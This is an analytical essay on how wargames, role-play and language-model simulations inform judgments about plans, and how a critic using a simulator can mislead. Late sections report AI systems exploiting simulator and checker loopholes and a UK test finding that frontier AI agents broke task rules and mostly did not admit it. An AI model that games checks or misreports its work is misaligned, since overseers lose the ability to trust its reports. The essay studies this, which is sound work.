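People can also mistake a scenario's assumptions for results. The British game of 1905, in which Grierson studied a war between Germany and France, assumed that Germany would enter Belgium only after months of fighting, and with a small force. According to Halstead, in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, this assumption influenced British strategy for years, although the game had not tested it. Halstead also disputes the British handbook's account of the game's influence. The army revised its mobilisation plans only in 1910, and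 Halstead finds no direct causal link between the game and the revision. The game is therefore weaker evidence than the handbook suggests that officials act on simulated failures.

False lessons from a game can be unusually convincing. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that playing a game affects people more like a real experience than like reading a report, "for good or ill". They describe how President Clinton asked Congress for $294 million more for counterterrorism in 1998, after he had read a novel about a biological attack and the White House had held a game on the same subject. An official who spends a day watching trucks get stuck at a bridge in a game may find it hard to doubt that the plan would fail, even if an umpire invented the obstruction.

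### The carriers at Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese naval officers met aboard the battleship Yamato to play through their plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) describes two occasions when umpires overturned a result that was bad for Japan.

In the more famous one, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk the Akagi and the Kaga. The chief umpire, Matome Ugaki, reduced the hits to three, so only the Kaga sank. Ugaki later brought a sunken carrier back for the next stage of the game. Hanson identifies it as the Akagi in one passage and the Kaga in another.

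Historians often cite this reversal as evidence of Japanese overconfidence, but Rubel thinks the umpires were right. Bombers flying level at high altitude had rarely managed to hit ships, and their success in the game came from a very unlikely dice roll. Hanson agrees that Ugaki was entitled to change the ruling. They have a good case, because letting the result stand might have taught the players to fear the wrong aircraft.

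The other reversal is much harder to defend. Red's carriers arrived earlier than the plan expected, attacked from an exposed flank and badly damaged the Japanese carriers. An umpire declared the move "impossible" and removed the threat. A month later, real American carriers attacked from essentially the same position and at the same time, and Japan lost all four carriers it had sent to Midway.

Accounts differ about whether the Japanese commanders ignored this danger. Rubel writes that somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet, and that the planners seem to have dismissed the question. In Hanson's account, Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of the Combined Fleet, asked it, and an air officer answered with a motto meaning roughly "We'll wipe them out". Yamamoto then ordered the carrier force to hold back half of its level bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case American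 ships appeared. The force did not follow this order in the battle. If Hanson is right, the game produced a useful warning, and the failure came later.

A critic at the table could have used Red's attack to argue that the plan could fail, but not that an ambush was likely. The American carriers were waiting because the Americans had decoded Japanese radio messages, and none of the Japanese players knew this. But even a small chance of losing the Japanese carriers justified a precaution that took few resources, and Rubel suggests that the planners should at least have searched that part of the ocean more thoroughly.

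Japan's success in the rest of the game was weak evidence for the plan. The planners had changed results and had assumed that six carriers would take part. Days later, a battle in the Coral Sea put two of them out of action, and Japan went ahead with the same plan using the other four.

### The restart of Millennium Challenge

In July 2002 the US armed forces held Millennium Challenge to test a new concept for defeating an enemy quickly. The exercise cost about $250 million and combined real troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, playing a hostile country in the Middle East. Washingtonian's *The Power of Wargaming–and its Limits* recounts how he sent orders by motorcycle courier and light signal, which Blue, the American side, had not prepared for. Small boats then surrounded the American fleet, fired cruise missiles and rammed ships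 with explosives. In a real war, the attack would have killed an estimated 20,000 Americans.

The organizers refloated the fleet and restarted the exercise with tight restrictions on Red. Van Riper eventually stepped down in protest, and Blue won. Hanson reports the arguments that followed. The organizers said that Van Riper had gone beyond Red's assigned role. Van Riper replied that they had promised free play but scripted the exercise, which he called "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". Senior officials denied any improper influence, but the head of the command that ran the exercise later regretted the conflict over free play. Blue's own commander defended Van Riper's methods.

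The restart was reasonable, because thousands of people had come to train and could not do so with the fleet sunk. Hanson notes that umpires may overrule a result for such a purpose if they record what happened and why. The restrictions did more to weaken the exercise as evidence. For example, the umpires stopped Red's anti-aircraft batteries from firing on Blue's landing, so the landing's success does not show whether it could have survived their fire. The organizers had tried to combine a free contest with a training exercise, and could not use the second round as evidence for the concept.

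Red's victory on the first day was evidence that the concept could fail, but it didn't show that a real fleet would have sunk. Judging that requires knowing whether boats of that size could carry the missiles, and whether a fleet expecting war would have let them come so close. Deciding who broke the rules wouldn't settle either question.

### Can a game refute a plan?

Hanson says military staffs should not treat winning a wargame as "validation" of a plan. Blue may win because Red never thought of the best reply, or because the umpires forbade it. Hanson also says a game can be successful even if Blue loses, provided the staff learns from the defeat and improves the plan. Commanders, in Hanson's view, should regard the results of a game as plausible rather than predictive.

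The staff can learn more from a loss than from a win, because one feasible move that defeats a plan is enough to refute a claim that it will always work. Games are a good way to find such moves. Hanson quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A Red player can think of moves that would never occur to Blue.

But the game only suggests the refutation, and someone has to check that the move would work in reality. Red must actually have the boats, the umpire's rulings must be realistic, and Blue's players must have followed the plan competently. Even then, a single defeat doesn't show that the plan would *probably* fail, because a competent Red player looks for the weakest point. Rubel similarly concludes that freely assessed games can expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

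Japan's wargames before the attack on Pearl Harbor show how planners can use a defeat in a game to improve a plan. In a September 1941 game, patrols from the team playing the Americans found the approaching fleet, and the defenders disrupted both waves of aircraft and sank two carriers. The planners rerouted the carriers to come from the north and make the last run at night, and the revised plan did much better. In October they discovered that they had too few tankers to refuel four carriers, so they found more tankers and eventually sent six carriers.

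The shortage of tankers was the stronger finding, because anyone could confirm it by counting ships. The loss of two carriers in the game depended on how the umpires thought American patrols would behave. That result still gave the planners a good reason to choose a safer route, but the success of the real attack doesn't prove that the original route would have failed.

### Evidence short of proof

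Most wargamers accept that games can train people and suggest hypotheses. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017), a paper from the US Air War College, argues that games can also test hypotheses, which many in the field deny.

Rubel objects that games with different purposes and designs are hard to compare, and that players do things they wouldn't do in reality. Murphy replies that the same objections would rule out much of social science. Researchers learn from case studies of different countries and periods, and psychologists learn from experiments in artificial settings. Murphy adds that a statistical test never proves a hypothesis and only supplies evidence to weigh with other evidence. Scientists don't abandon a theory over one odd result, though they may if odd results accumulate. Murphy concludes that a game should count as evidence, even if the evidence is weak.

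Murphy is right that evidence need not amount to proof, but the comparison with case studies goes too far. A historian who studies a failed invasion is studying something that happened, whereas the result of a game comes partly from the designer's rules. If those rules give a missile an 80% chance of hitting, playing the game a hundred times won't reveal that the real figure is 30%.

A wargame is more like an experiment when it is used to study players' decisions than when it is used to predict battle outcomes, because the players make real decisions in imaginary battles. Rubel concedes that when players use real communications equipment and pass real orders, analysts can treat what happens between them as experimental data. Games can therefore test a hypothesis about how a staff handles conflicting reports more directly than one about how many ships will sink. The players may still not choose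 as a real enemy would.

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how strongly a defeat in a game counts against a plan. Suppose that 20% of convoy plans are bad, and that a game defeats 60% of bad plans and 40% of good ones. One defeat then raises the probability that a plan is bad from 20% to 27%, and defeats in three independent games would raise it to 46%. But if the same umpire makes the same doubtful ruling about a bridge in all three games, the second and third defeats add almost no evidence. And if the umpires decided in advance that a convoy would be late, its lateness in the game is not evidence that the plan is bad.

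### When the real war is a different test

Before Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, American officers ran eight major tabletop games to test plans for it. Halstead cites a *Washington Post* report that Ukrainian officials later judged the games unsuccessful because "it doesn't work like that now". The war combined long trench lines with drones constantly overhead, unlike anything NATO forces had experienced.

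Critics of this verdict in the wargaming community replied that Ukraine did not adopt the plan the games had produced. If so, the outcome of the counteroffensive can't show whether that plan would have worked.

This reply rebuts one bad argument against the plan, but it doesn't show that the games were sound. The officials' complaint may still be correct if the rules understated what drones can do to an attacking force. Whichever plan Ukraine followed afterwards, someone could check this by comparing the rules with what drones were doing at the front before the games.

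Other games about the same war allow a closer comparison. Marine Corps University ran a four-day game of a Russian invasion in the two weeks before the real one. War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War*, written by people who had run and played the game, reports that the opening of the invasion looked much like it, with two major differences. But RAND, an American research organization, later reviewed its own earlier games about Russia because the real Russian forces had performed relatively poorly. Perhaps an army's first moves are fairly easy to guess from roads and borders, while its competence is harder to judge. One close match, described by the people who ran the game, is also weak evidence that such games are reliable.

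### Playing the same war 24 times

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tried to overcome the weakness of single games by playing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports the results of these games, which were all set in 2026 and used the same rules. CSIS based some rules on past operations, including the landings at Normandy and Okinawa, and others on the theoretical performance of weapons. It played a base scenario, with the assumptions it thought most likely, three times. In the other games, it changed assumptions to see what difference each would make.

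In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan remained autonomous, but the defenders suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and in three weeks suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. Whether the defence succeeded depends on whether its goal was only to keep Taiwan autonomous or also to keep losses tolerable.

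Victory in "most scenarios" can't be read as a probability of victory, because the designers didn't choose which scenarios to play, or how often, in proportion to their likelihood. When the team expected to play 22 games, Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* reported that the United States was heavily involved in all but one. A series in which Taiwan often fought alone could have produced a very different count under the same rules.

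To estimate the probability that the plan will fail, the official has to weight each scenario by how likely it is, and the games don't provide those weights. Suppose a critic plays 20 games, 16 with the valley road open and four with it closed, and the convoy is late only in those four. The plan fails in 20% of the games, but if the road closes in half of all floods, the chance of failure in a flood is 50%.

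Playing one scenario three times is also too few to rule out luck. A plan that succeeds in all three plays could still have a quite low true success rate under those rules. For example, a plan that works only 37% of the time will succeed in all three plays in about one of every 20 sets of three.

Cancian and colleagues say their method is "not predictive", but they think a varied series of games can give insight into the range of outcomes and into which assumptions matter most. The games are better used to compare scenarios than to predict an outcome, because the rules stay the same while an assumption changes. From the 24 games, the team identified four conditions for defeating the invasion, including that American forces could fight from their bases in Japan. A planner who doesn't know the probability of victory can still use that finding by asking whether Japan would allow it.

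Rubel warns against drawing conclusions from how often something happens across different games. He imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the designers were testing the ships' defences. In the other, the umpires sank the ships to see how the staff would report the losses. Adding the sinkings together would make the ships look vulnerable for no good reason. The CSIS series largely avoids this problem by using the same rules in all 24 games, but any error in those rules affects every game.

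For example, 90% of the aircraft losses in the series occurred on the ground. A result that consistent, across many players and strategies, is probably largely due to the rules for missile attacks on airfields. An official should ask a weapons engineer to check those rules first. Some of them can't be fully checked. Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world data on how a Chinese YJ-12 missile would perform against an American destroyer.

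Other games may produce different results. The Washington Times (2023) reported that, according to analysts and game organizers, China often wins the US military's classified games. Those games may use better data, harsher scenarios or different rules, and outsiders can't tell which. CSIS later ran 26 games of a blockade, in *Lights Out?*, because China might try to cut Taiwan off instead of landing troops. A defence that defeats every simulated landing could still fail against a blockade, which invasion games don't test.

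## How well do role-players and language models predict real opponents?

Many plans fail only if somebody reacts in a certain way. In the tabletop game, the convoy was late because the player running the hospital closed the bridge to trucks. A simulated failure like this depends on a prediction about what a person would do, and if that prediction is wrong, an accurate model of the bridge won't correct it. Researchers have measured how often such predictions come true, first with people playing the opponents and more recently with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

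### Students in the roles of real opponents

When New Zealand's government broke up the rest of its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a private rival, Contact Energy, played the managers of the competing companies in trading simulations. They ignored the result because their behavior in the simulations was so different from what they expected in the real market, but one of them later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

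In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) described six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and asked people to pick the actual decision in each from a list. People with no special knowledge, using only their own judgment, were right 28% of the time, hardly better than the 27% expected from guessing. Game theorists, who study mathematically how parties choose when each one's best move depends on the others, were right 37% of the time. Role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time. It took 933 people, mostly students, to produce 158 of them.

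Each role-player read about one role, took it on, and then read a description of the conflict. The players met and acted it out, usually for an hour or less, and their decision was the forecast. The interaction seems to matter more than the information about roles, because in an earlier experiment, reading the role descriptions without acting them out did not improve people's predictions.

Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. Green also dropped a case about a drug company's board, because nobody in it had represented the consumers on the other side. Game theorists had been right about that case 84% of the time, and without it their average in the first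 study fell from 37% to 28%. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
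| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play predicted best in all eight conflicts, and the most common role-play outcome was right in seven. Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green admits, and all eight were easy to find information about. Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, whereas a real forecaster has to think of the options beforehand. For three of the conflicts, most of the people Green asked to check the lists thought no option entirely matched what had happened.

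The comparison may also be unfair to game theory, since nothing shows that the game theorists built formal models. They were unpaid volunteers, 21 of the 558 people Green first approached. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that the first study's biases favoured game theory and that role-play's true advantage is probably larger than measured. Armstrong is not neutral, because he and his colleagues ran about three quarters of the role-plays in that study.

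The result gives a judge reason to use role-play for predictions, but not to trust any single play. On average, plays were wrong about one final decision 38% of the time. If a simulated failure depends on three independent choices, each with a 62% chance of being right, all three will be right only 24% of the time. A critic with no time for role-play could look for similar past conflicts. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who used such analogies in a structured way were right 45% of the time.

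### Language models at the table

A language model can play a role thousands of times for the cost of a few human games. Researchers usually test whether it plays as people do, which is easier to measure than whether it predicts real opponents. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. The players advised the American president in two moves, which offered 21 possible actions in total.

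GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of only ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, although both are more capable models. Some of the differences were serious. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, than when the briefing left them out.

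The simulated teams also lacked the variety of real ones. Their members rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate; Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change any model's choices. A critic therefore could not have used these models to show how a reckless commander would respond.

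Human teams were more consistent from one move to the next than GPT-4o. They acted aggressively in the second move 65% of the time after a de-escalatory first move and 94% of the time after an aggressive one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 100%.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four exercises written for students at American universities. Groups of students had played countries or organisations in crises over the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire, choosing actions from menus of three to six options. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

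Part of that fall is probably because the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round. Two groups of students would also sometimes disagree, so even a perfect imitation of students in general would score below 100%. But a model that acts like people in its opening move may not do so later, and a simulated failure often depends on the later moves. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, with a large increase for Gemini and Claude and a smaller one for ChatGPT. The students also escalated, by an amount somewhere in between.

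### Ninety-five per cent of games went nuclear

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

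This result alone doesn't show that a plan for managing a crisis would end in nuclear war, because the rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more drastic action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk. Some of the 95% must come from these choices, but no people played the game, so the figure can't be compared with what human players would have done under the same rules. Only games with human players, or with different rules, could show how much the choices mattered.

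The results also varied widely with the model and the scenario. In the same alliance crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

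*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which all five models tested were also prone to sudden escalation. But models don't always escalate too much, so a judge can't simply discount every simulated war by the same amount. Payne calls GPT-5.2 "pathologically passive" in the games without deadlines, and an opponent that is too passive produces false confidence instead of false alarms. Payne thinks such simulations can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis, but "only if properly calibrated" against how people are known to reason.

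### A thousand runs with one wrong assumption

Suppose a critic has a language model play the hospital manager in 1,000 runs of the convoy plan, and the convoy is late in 800 of them. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. That interval reflects only random variation between runs, not mistakes in the critic's instructions. The critic told the model that ambulances need the bridge to themselves, and in every run the manager closed it to trucks for hours. The real manager would let trucks cross between ambulances. When the official has the runs repeated with that changed, the convoy is late in only 50 out of 1,000.

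The first set of runs gave an accurate answer to the wrong question, namely how often the convoy would be late if the manager closed the bridge. Running it 100,000 times would narrow the interval to a quarter of a point on either side of 80%, and the true figure would still be 5%. For the average of *n* independent runs,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

More runs shrink only the second term and leave the bias, the error that all the runs share.

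The official may not know whether the manager would close the bridge. If the probability of closure is *q*, the chance that the convoy is late is 0.80*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*). That chance is 20% if *q* is 0.2 and exceeds 50% only if *q* is above 0.6. The 2,000 runs help find this threshold, but they contain no information about *q*.

Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may share the bias. Solopova and colleagues found that their six models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, and suggest that similar training may be the reason. Human players can share a bias too. Only 29% of the role-plays of the Dutch artists' protest reached the real decision, so running many more with similar students would probably have made the wrong forecast look more certain.

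Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured a bias of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then had it predict how the person would respond in 19 new studies. On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the real people's mean answer by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as inaccurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. A company could therefore learn more about its average customer by surveying 50 customers than by simulating a million.

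### The missing extremes

An accurate average can still mislead if the plan depends on unusual people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that on 154 of the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues measured, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they imitated.

For example, suppose households in the flooded town wait an average of 24 hours for water before driving out to look for some, with a standard deviation of 8 hours. If the waiting times follow a normal distribution, about 7% of households will leave within the first 12 hours. In a town of 10,000 households, that puts about 670 cars on the hill road, in the way of the trucks. A simulation with the right average but half the standard deviation would predict about 13 cars. The planner would see a clear road in every run, and the plan would fail because the simulation had left out most of the households that leave early.

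Too little variety among simulated people can favour either side in a debate about a plan. It hides failures that begin with a few extreme reactions, as it does here. But if the typical simulated person reacts badly to the plan, it hides the people who would have reacted well, so failure looks more certain than it is.

### The argument over validating simulated people

Supporters of simulated people cite some high accuracy figures. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which language models given interviews with 1,000 people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Another team reported 88% for models of individual people based on their answers to a long questionnaire.

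Peng and colleagues, including Olivier Toubia from that second team, tested the team's twins on new questions. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Giving the model 500 of a person's answers had therefore added almost nothing to its accuracy. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting personality, and warns that a low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured the individual.

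Predicting groups may be easier than predicting individuals. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues against dismissing all such simulations, because there is evidence that they can reproduce some collective patterns under the right conditions. That would be enough for a plan that depends on the public, but not for one that depends on a particular general or hospital manager.

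Hullman and colleagues mainly criticize the practice of showing that a model matches people in one setting and then using it in another where there is no human data. A critic of a plan does the same thing by saying that a model "plays like a human" and then having it play a particular enemy. Their review includes a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But the models also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a single model had both rates, an effect in the simulation would be no evidence of an effect in people, because the model would show one about as often whether or not people did.

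Hullman and colleagues give two conditions for safely using a model in place of people. First, the test cases must not have been in the model's training data, or its score will overstate how well it handles new ones. This would be a problem for anyone repeating Green's experiment with a language model, since Green put descriptions of the conflicts online years ago. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity being estimated. They cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased an estimate by about 30%, because a small error that always affects the same group doesn't average out.

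An official cannot reliably judge a simulated opponent by the reasons it gives. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, much of it fluent and plausible. But Hullman and colleagues warn that models' explanations can leave out things that influenced their answers, and even an accurate explanation would describe the model's choice, not the real opponent's.

Statistical calibration, the alternative they prefer, uses a sample of real people to correct the model. Suppose 10% of 10,000 simulated households drive out for water on the first day. The official then surveys 200 real households. The model predicts that 12% of them would go, but 25% say they would. Adding the 13-point difference to the original 10% gives a corrected estimate of 23%. The official can also calculate a margin of error, though people don't always do what they tell a survey.

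This removes the bias, but most of the information now comes from the survey. How much the model adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. With a correlation of 0.20, as in Peng and colleagues' study, a correction of this type reduces the variance by at most 4% (0.20²). Surveying 200 households with the model's help would at best be about as good as surveying 208 without it.

Calibration also requires surveying real people, which researchers can do with customers or residents but not with the enemy general whose decision would defeat a plan. At best, they have records of what the general did before, perhaps in different circumstances. Hullman and colleagues accept a more modest use of simulated people, as a source of ideas that researchers then test on real people. Even when nobody can ask the opponent, a feasible reaction from the model shows that the plan can fail. To show that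 it probably will, the critic needs evidence about that opponent from outside the simulation.

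## How can a debater mislead with a simulator?

A critic rewarded for winning debates has a reason to look for errors in the simulator, such as a hospital manager who behaves unrealistically, and build a case on them, even if they were honest mistakes. The critic can mislead without intending to, because a search for runs in which convoys arrive late will turn up errors in the simulator as readily as weaknesses in the plan. The planner can mislead in the same way by searching for runs in which the plan succeeds.

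### Failures that exist only in the software

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use artificial evolution, which copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes and then scores the copies. In several, the top scores came from errors in the simulated physics. One researcher wanted software that would brake an aircraft landing on a carrier without straining the plane or the pilot. The search almost immediately produced solutions with near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain.

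Another simulator, for soft robots, saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The search produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The software corrected this by pushing the cells back up, and the repeated pushes moved the robots along.

Both faults made a bad design look good because the researchers were searching for high scores, so a critic searching for failures can expect to find faults that make a good plan look bad. The closest case in the collection is a 1997 class tournament where students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. A critic could likewise enter a road closure that crashes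 the routing software, and the simulator would record 40 trucks as never arriving.

An unexpected result may be sound, or it may come from a fault in the simulator. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to jump in from a ramp, which would work with real ramps too. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the fort, which worked only because the software let an agent move a box while standing on it. A judge who knew only that the seekers had got into the fort could not have told whether they had used a sound tactic or exploited a fault in the software.

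The software that scores a result can also be at fault. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, 2025) describes tests of a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs that search for mathematical objects, a checker scores what they find, and the model then rewrites the best programs again. The paper reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the checkers. One loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested it only at separate points. For example, a checker that tests only whole numbers will accept 1 − 3 sin²(π*x*) as positive, because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it falls to −2 halfway between them. In a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery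 at scale*, Tao calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding such exploits.

Mathematicians can sometimes make up for a loose checker with a formal proof. For one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the looseness of the original checker no longer mattered. Georgiev and colleagues could do this only where the proof was simple enough. Nobody can state as a theorem that a district would flood, so the official has to rely on weaker checks.

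One check is to repeat the run with a shorter time step. This would expose a flaw like the drifting robots, which depended on long steps, because how often the software updates its clock shouldn't affect a real queue at a bridge. The official can also ask for a version that stops whenever something impossible happens, such as a truck in two places at once. Experts may recognise nonsense that no such rule forbids. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for the underground rock layout that would best explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

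Fixing one fault in a simulator may only expose another. When a team used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists changed their model to prevent this, and the program then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. If the first two failures a critic presents turn out to be software faults, the official should trust the third much less.

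AI agents also take forbidden shortcuts without being told to. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside a task's limits or does something the rules prohibit. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 cybersecurity test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most models would not admit it afterwards. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor reviewing the runs may miss some cases.

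These figures measure how often agents cheated on tasks in tests. They don't directly show how often an agent would present a simulator fault as a flaw in a plan. But even a much lower rate would matter for a debater that makes many runs. If each run independently had a 1% chance of involving a cheat, the chance of at least one cheat in 200 runs would be 87%.

### One failure out of twenty

A critic can also mislead by making many runs and reporting only the failures, without exploiting any particular fault in the simulator. In the earlier example, 20% of plans like this one would fail, and the simulator predicted failure for 90% of those and for 15% of the plans that would work. A simulated failure therefore raised the probability of a real one from 20% to 60%. That calculation assumed that the critic made only one run or chose which run to report before seeing the results.

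Suppose the critic instead tries 20 variants of the scenario, with different weather, loads and departure times, and that the simulator's errors in each are independent. A sound plan survives all 20 with a probability of 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. The critic therefore has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure even if the plan is sound, and is virtually certain to find one if it is bad. The probability that the plan is bad, given that the critic has found a failure, is

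0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.96) ≈ 0.21

The official has learned almost nothing. Even a few extra attempts weaken the evidence considerably.

| Variants tried | Chance that a sound plan fails at least once | Chance that the plan is bad if the critic reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 47% |
| 5 | 56% | 31% |
| 10 | 80% | 24% |
| 20 | 96% | 21% |

A planner can likewise search the variants for a success. A bad plan has a 10% chance of succeeding in each variant, so it has an 88% chance of succeeding in at least one of 20. A success found this way lowers the probability of failure only from 20% to 18%, whereas a success in a single run would lower it to about 3%.

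Real variants are rarely independent. If the simulator makes the bridge too slow, it does so in every variant. Trying more variants then helps the critic less, because a sound plan that passes one will probably pass the others. If all the variants always gave the same result, a reported failure would still mean a 60% chance that the plan is bad. The official usually can't tell where between 21% and 60% the true figure is, especially if the critic hasn't said how many variants it tried.

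One run is still enough to establish the narrower claim that the plan *can* fail, if the official has confirmed every step of that run. The number of discarded runs matters when the official relies on the simulator's track record instead.

With a full log of the runs, the official can use all 20 results. If the errors are independent, a bad plan will fail in about 18 variants and a sound one in about three. A log with three failures is therefore strong evidence that the plan is sound, although any of the three would have looked alarming alone. Georgiev and colleagues similarly reported AlphaEvolve's results on all 67 problems, even those they had tried only briefly, so readers can see that the system usually rediscovered the best known solution and improved on it in only some cases.

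A critic with its own copy of the simulator can search in private for a scenario in which the plan fails, then log only that run on the official's computer. To prevent this, the official can choose the scenarios in advance, for example by drawing ten dates at random from the district's flood records and requiring a run for each. Ten random dates will probably miss a rare but dangerous combination of events that a search would find, so the official should still let the critic submit a scenario of its own, but treat the result only as a claim that the plan can fail.

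### Inputs and the definition of failure

Fixing the date of a flood still leaves a critic many other inputs to choose. Some may be wrong, as several were in Halliburton's last run before the Macondo blowout, but a careful critic can mislead using only defensible figures. Suppose nobody knows exactly how fast the trucks drive, how long each takes to cross the bridge, how many break down, how long refuelling takes or when the valley road closes. The critic sets each of the five to a value so bad that the real one has only a 10% chance of being as bad or worse. An expert would call any one of these values pessimistic but possible. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are at least that bad is 1 in 100,000.

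A simulation's inputs may not be independent. One storm can both slow the trucks and close the road, so the two together are more likely than if they were independent. The official should ask for the probability of the whole combination as well as the source of each figure. The official can then find which inputs the failure depends on by resetting them to their most likely values, first one at a time and then in groups.

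The critic can also choose what to call a failure. In the run that ends at hour 57, the first truck reaches the town at hour 18 and another arrives every hour after that, so 31 of the 40 have arrived by hour 48. The planner promised that all 40 would arrive by then, so the critic can truthfully report that the plan failed, and the planner can truthfully reply that more than three quarters of the water arrived on time. If the town needs only 30 truckloads in the first two days, it gets enough water even though nine trucks are late.

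A badly chosen measure can also reward a useless plan. Lehman and colleagues describe an automatic repair program that "fixed" a faulty sorting routine by making it always return an empty list. The routine passed because the test checked only for numbers out of order, and an empty list has none. Similarly, if a simulation scores a convoy plan only by how many trucks arrive late, a plan in which the convoy never leaves gets a perfect score.

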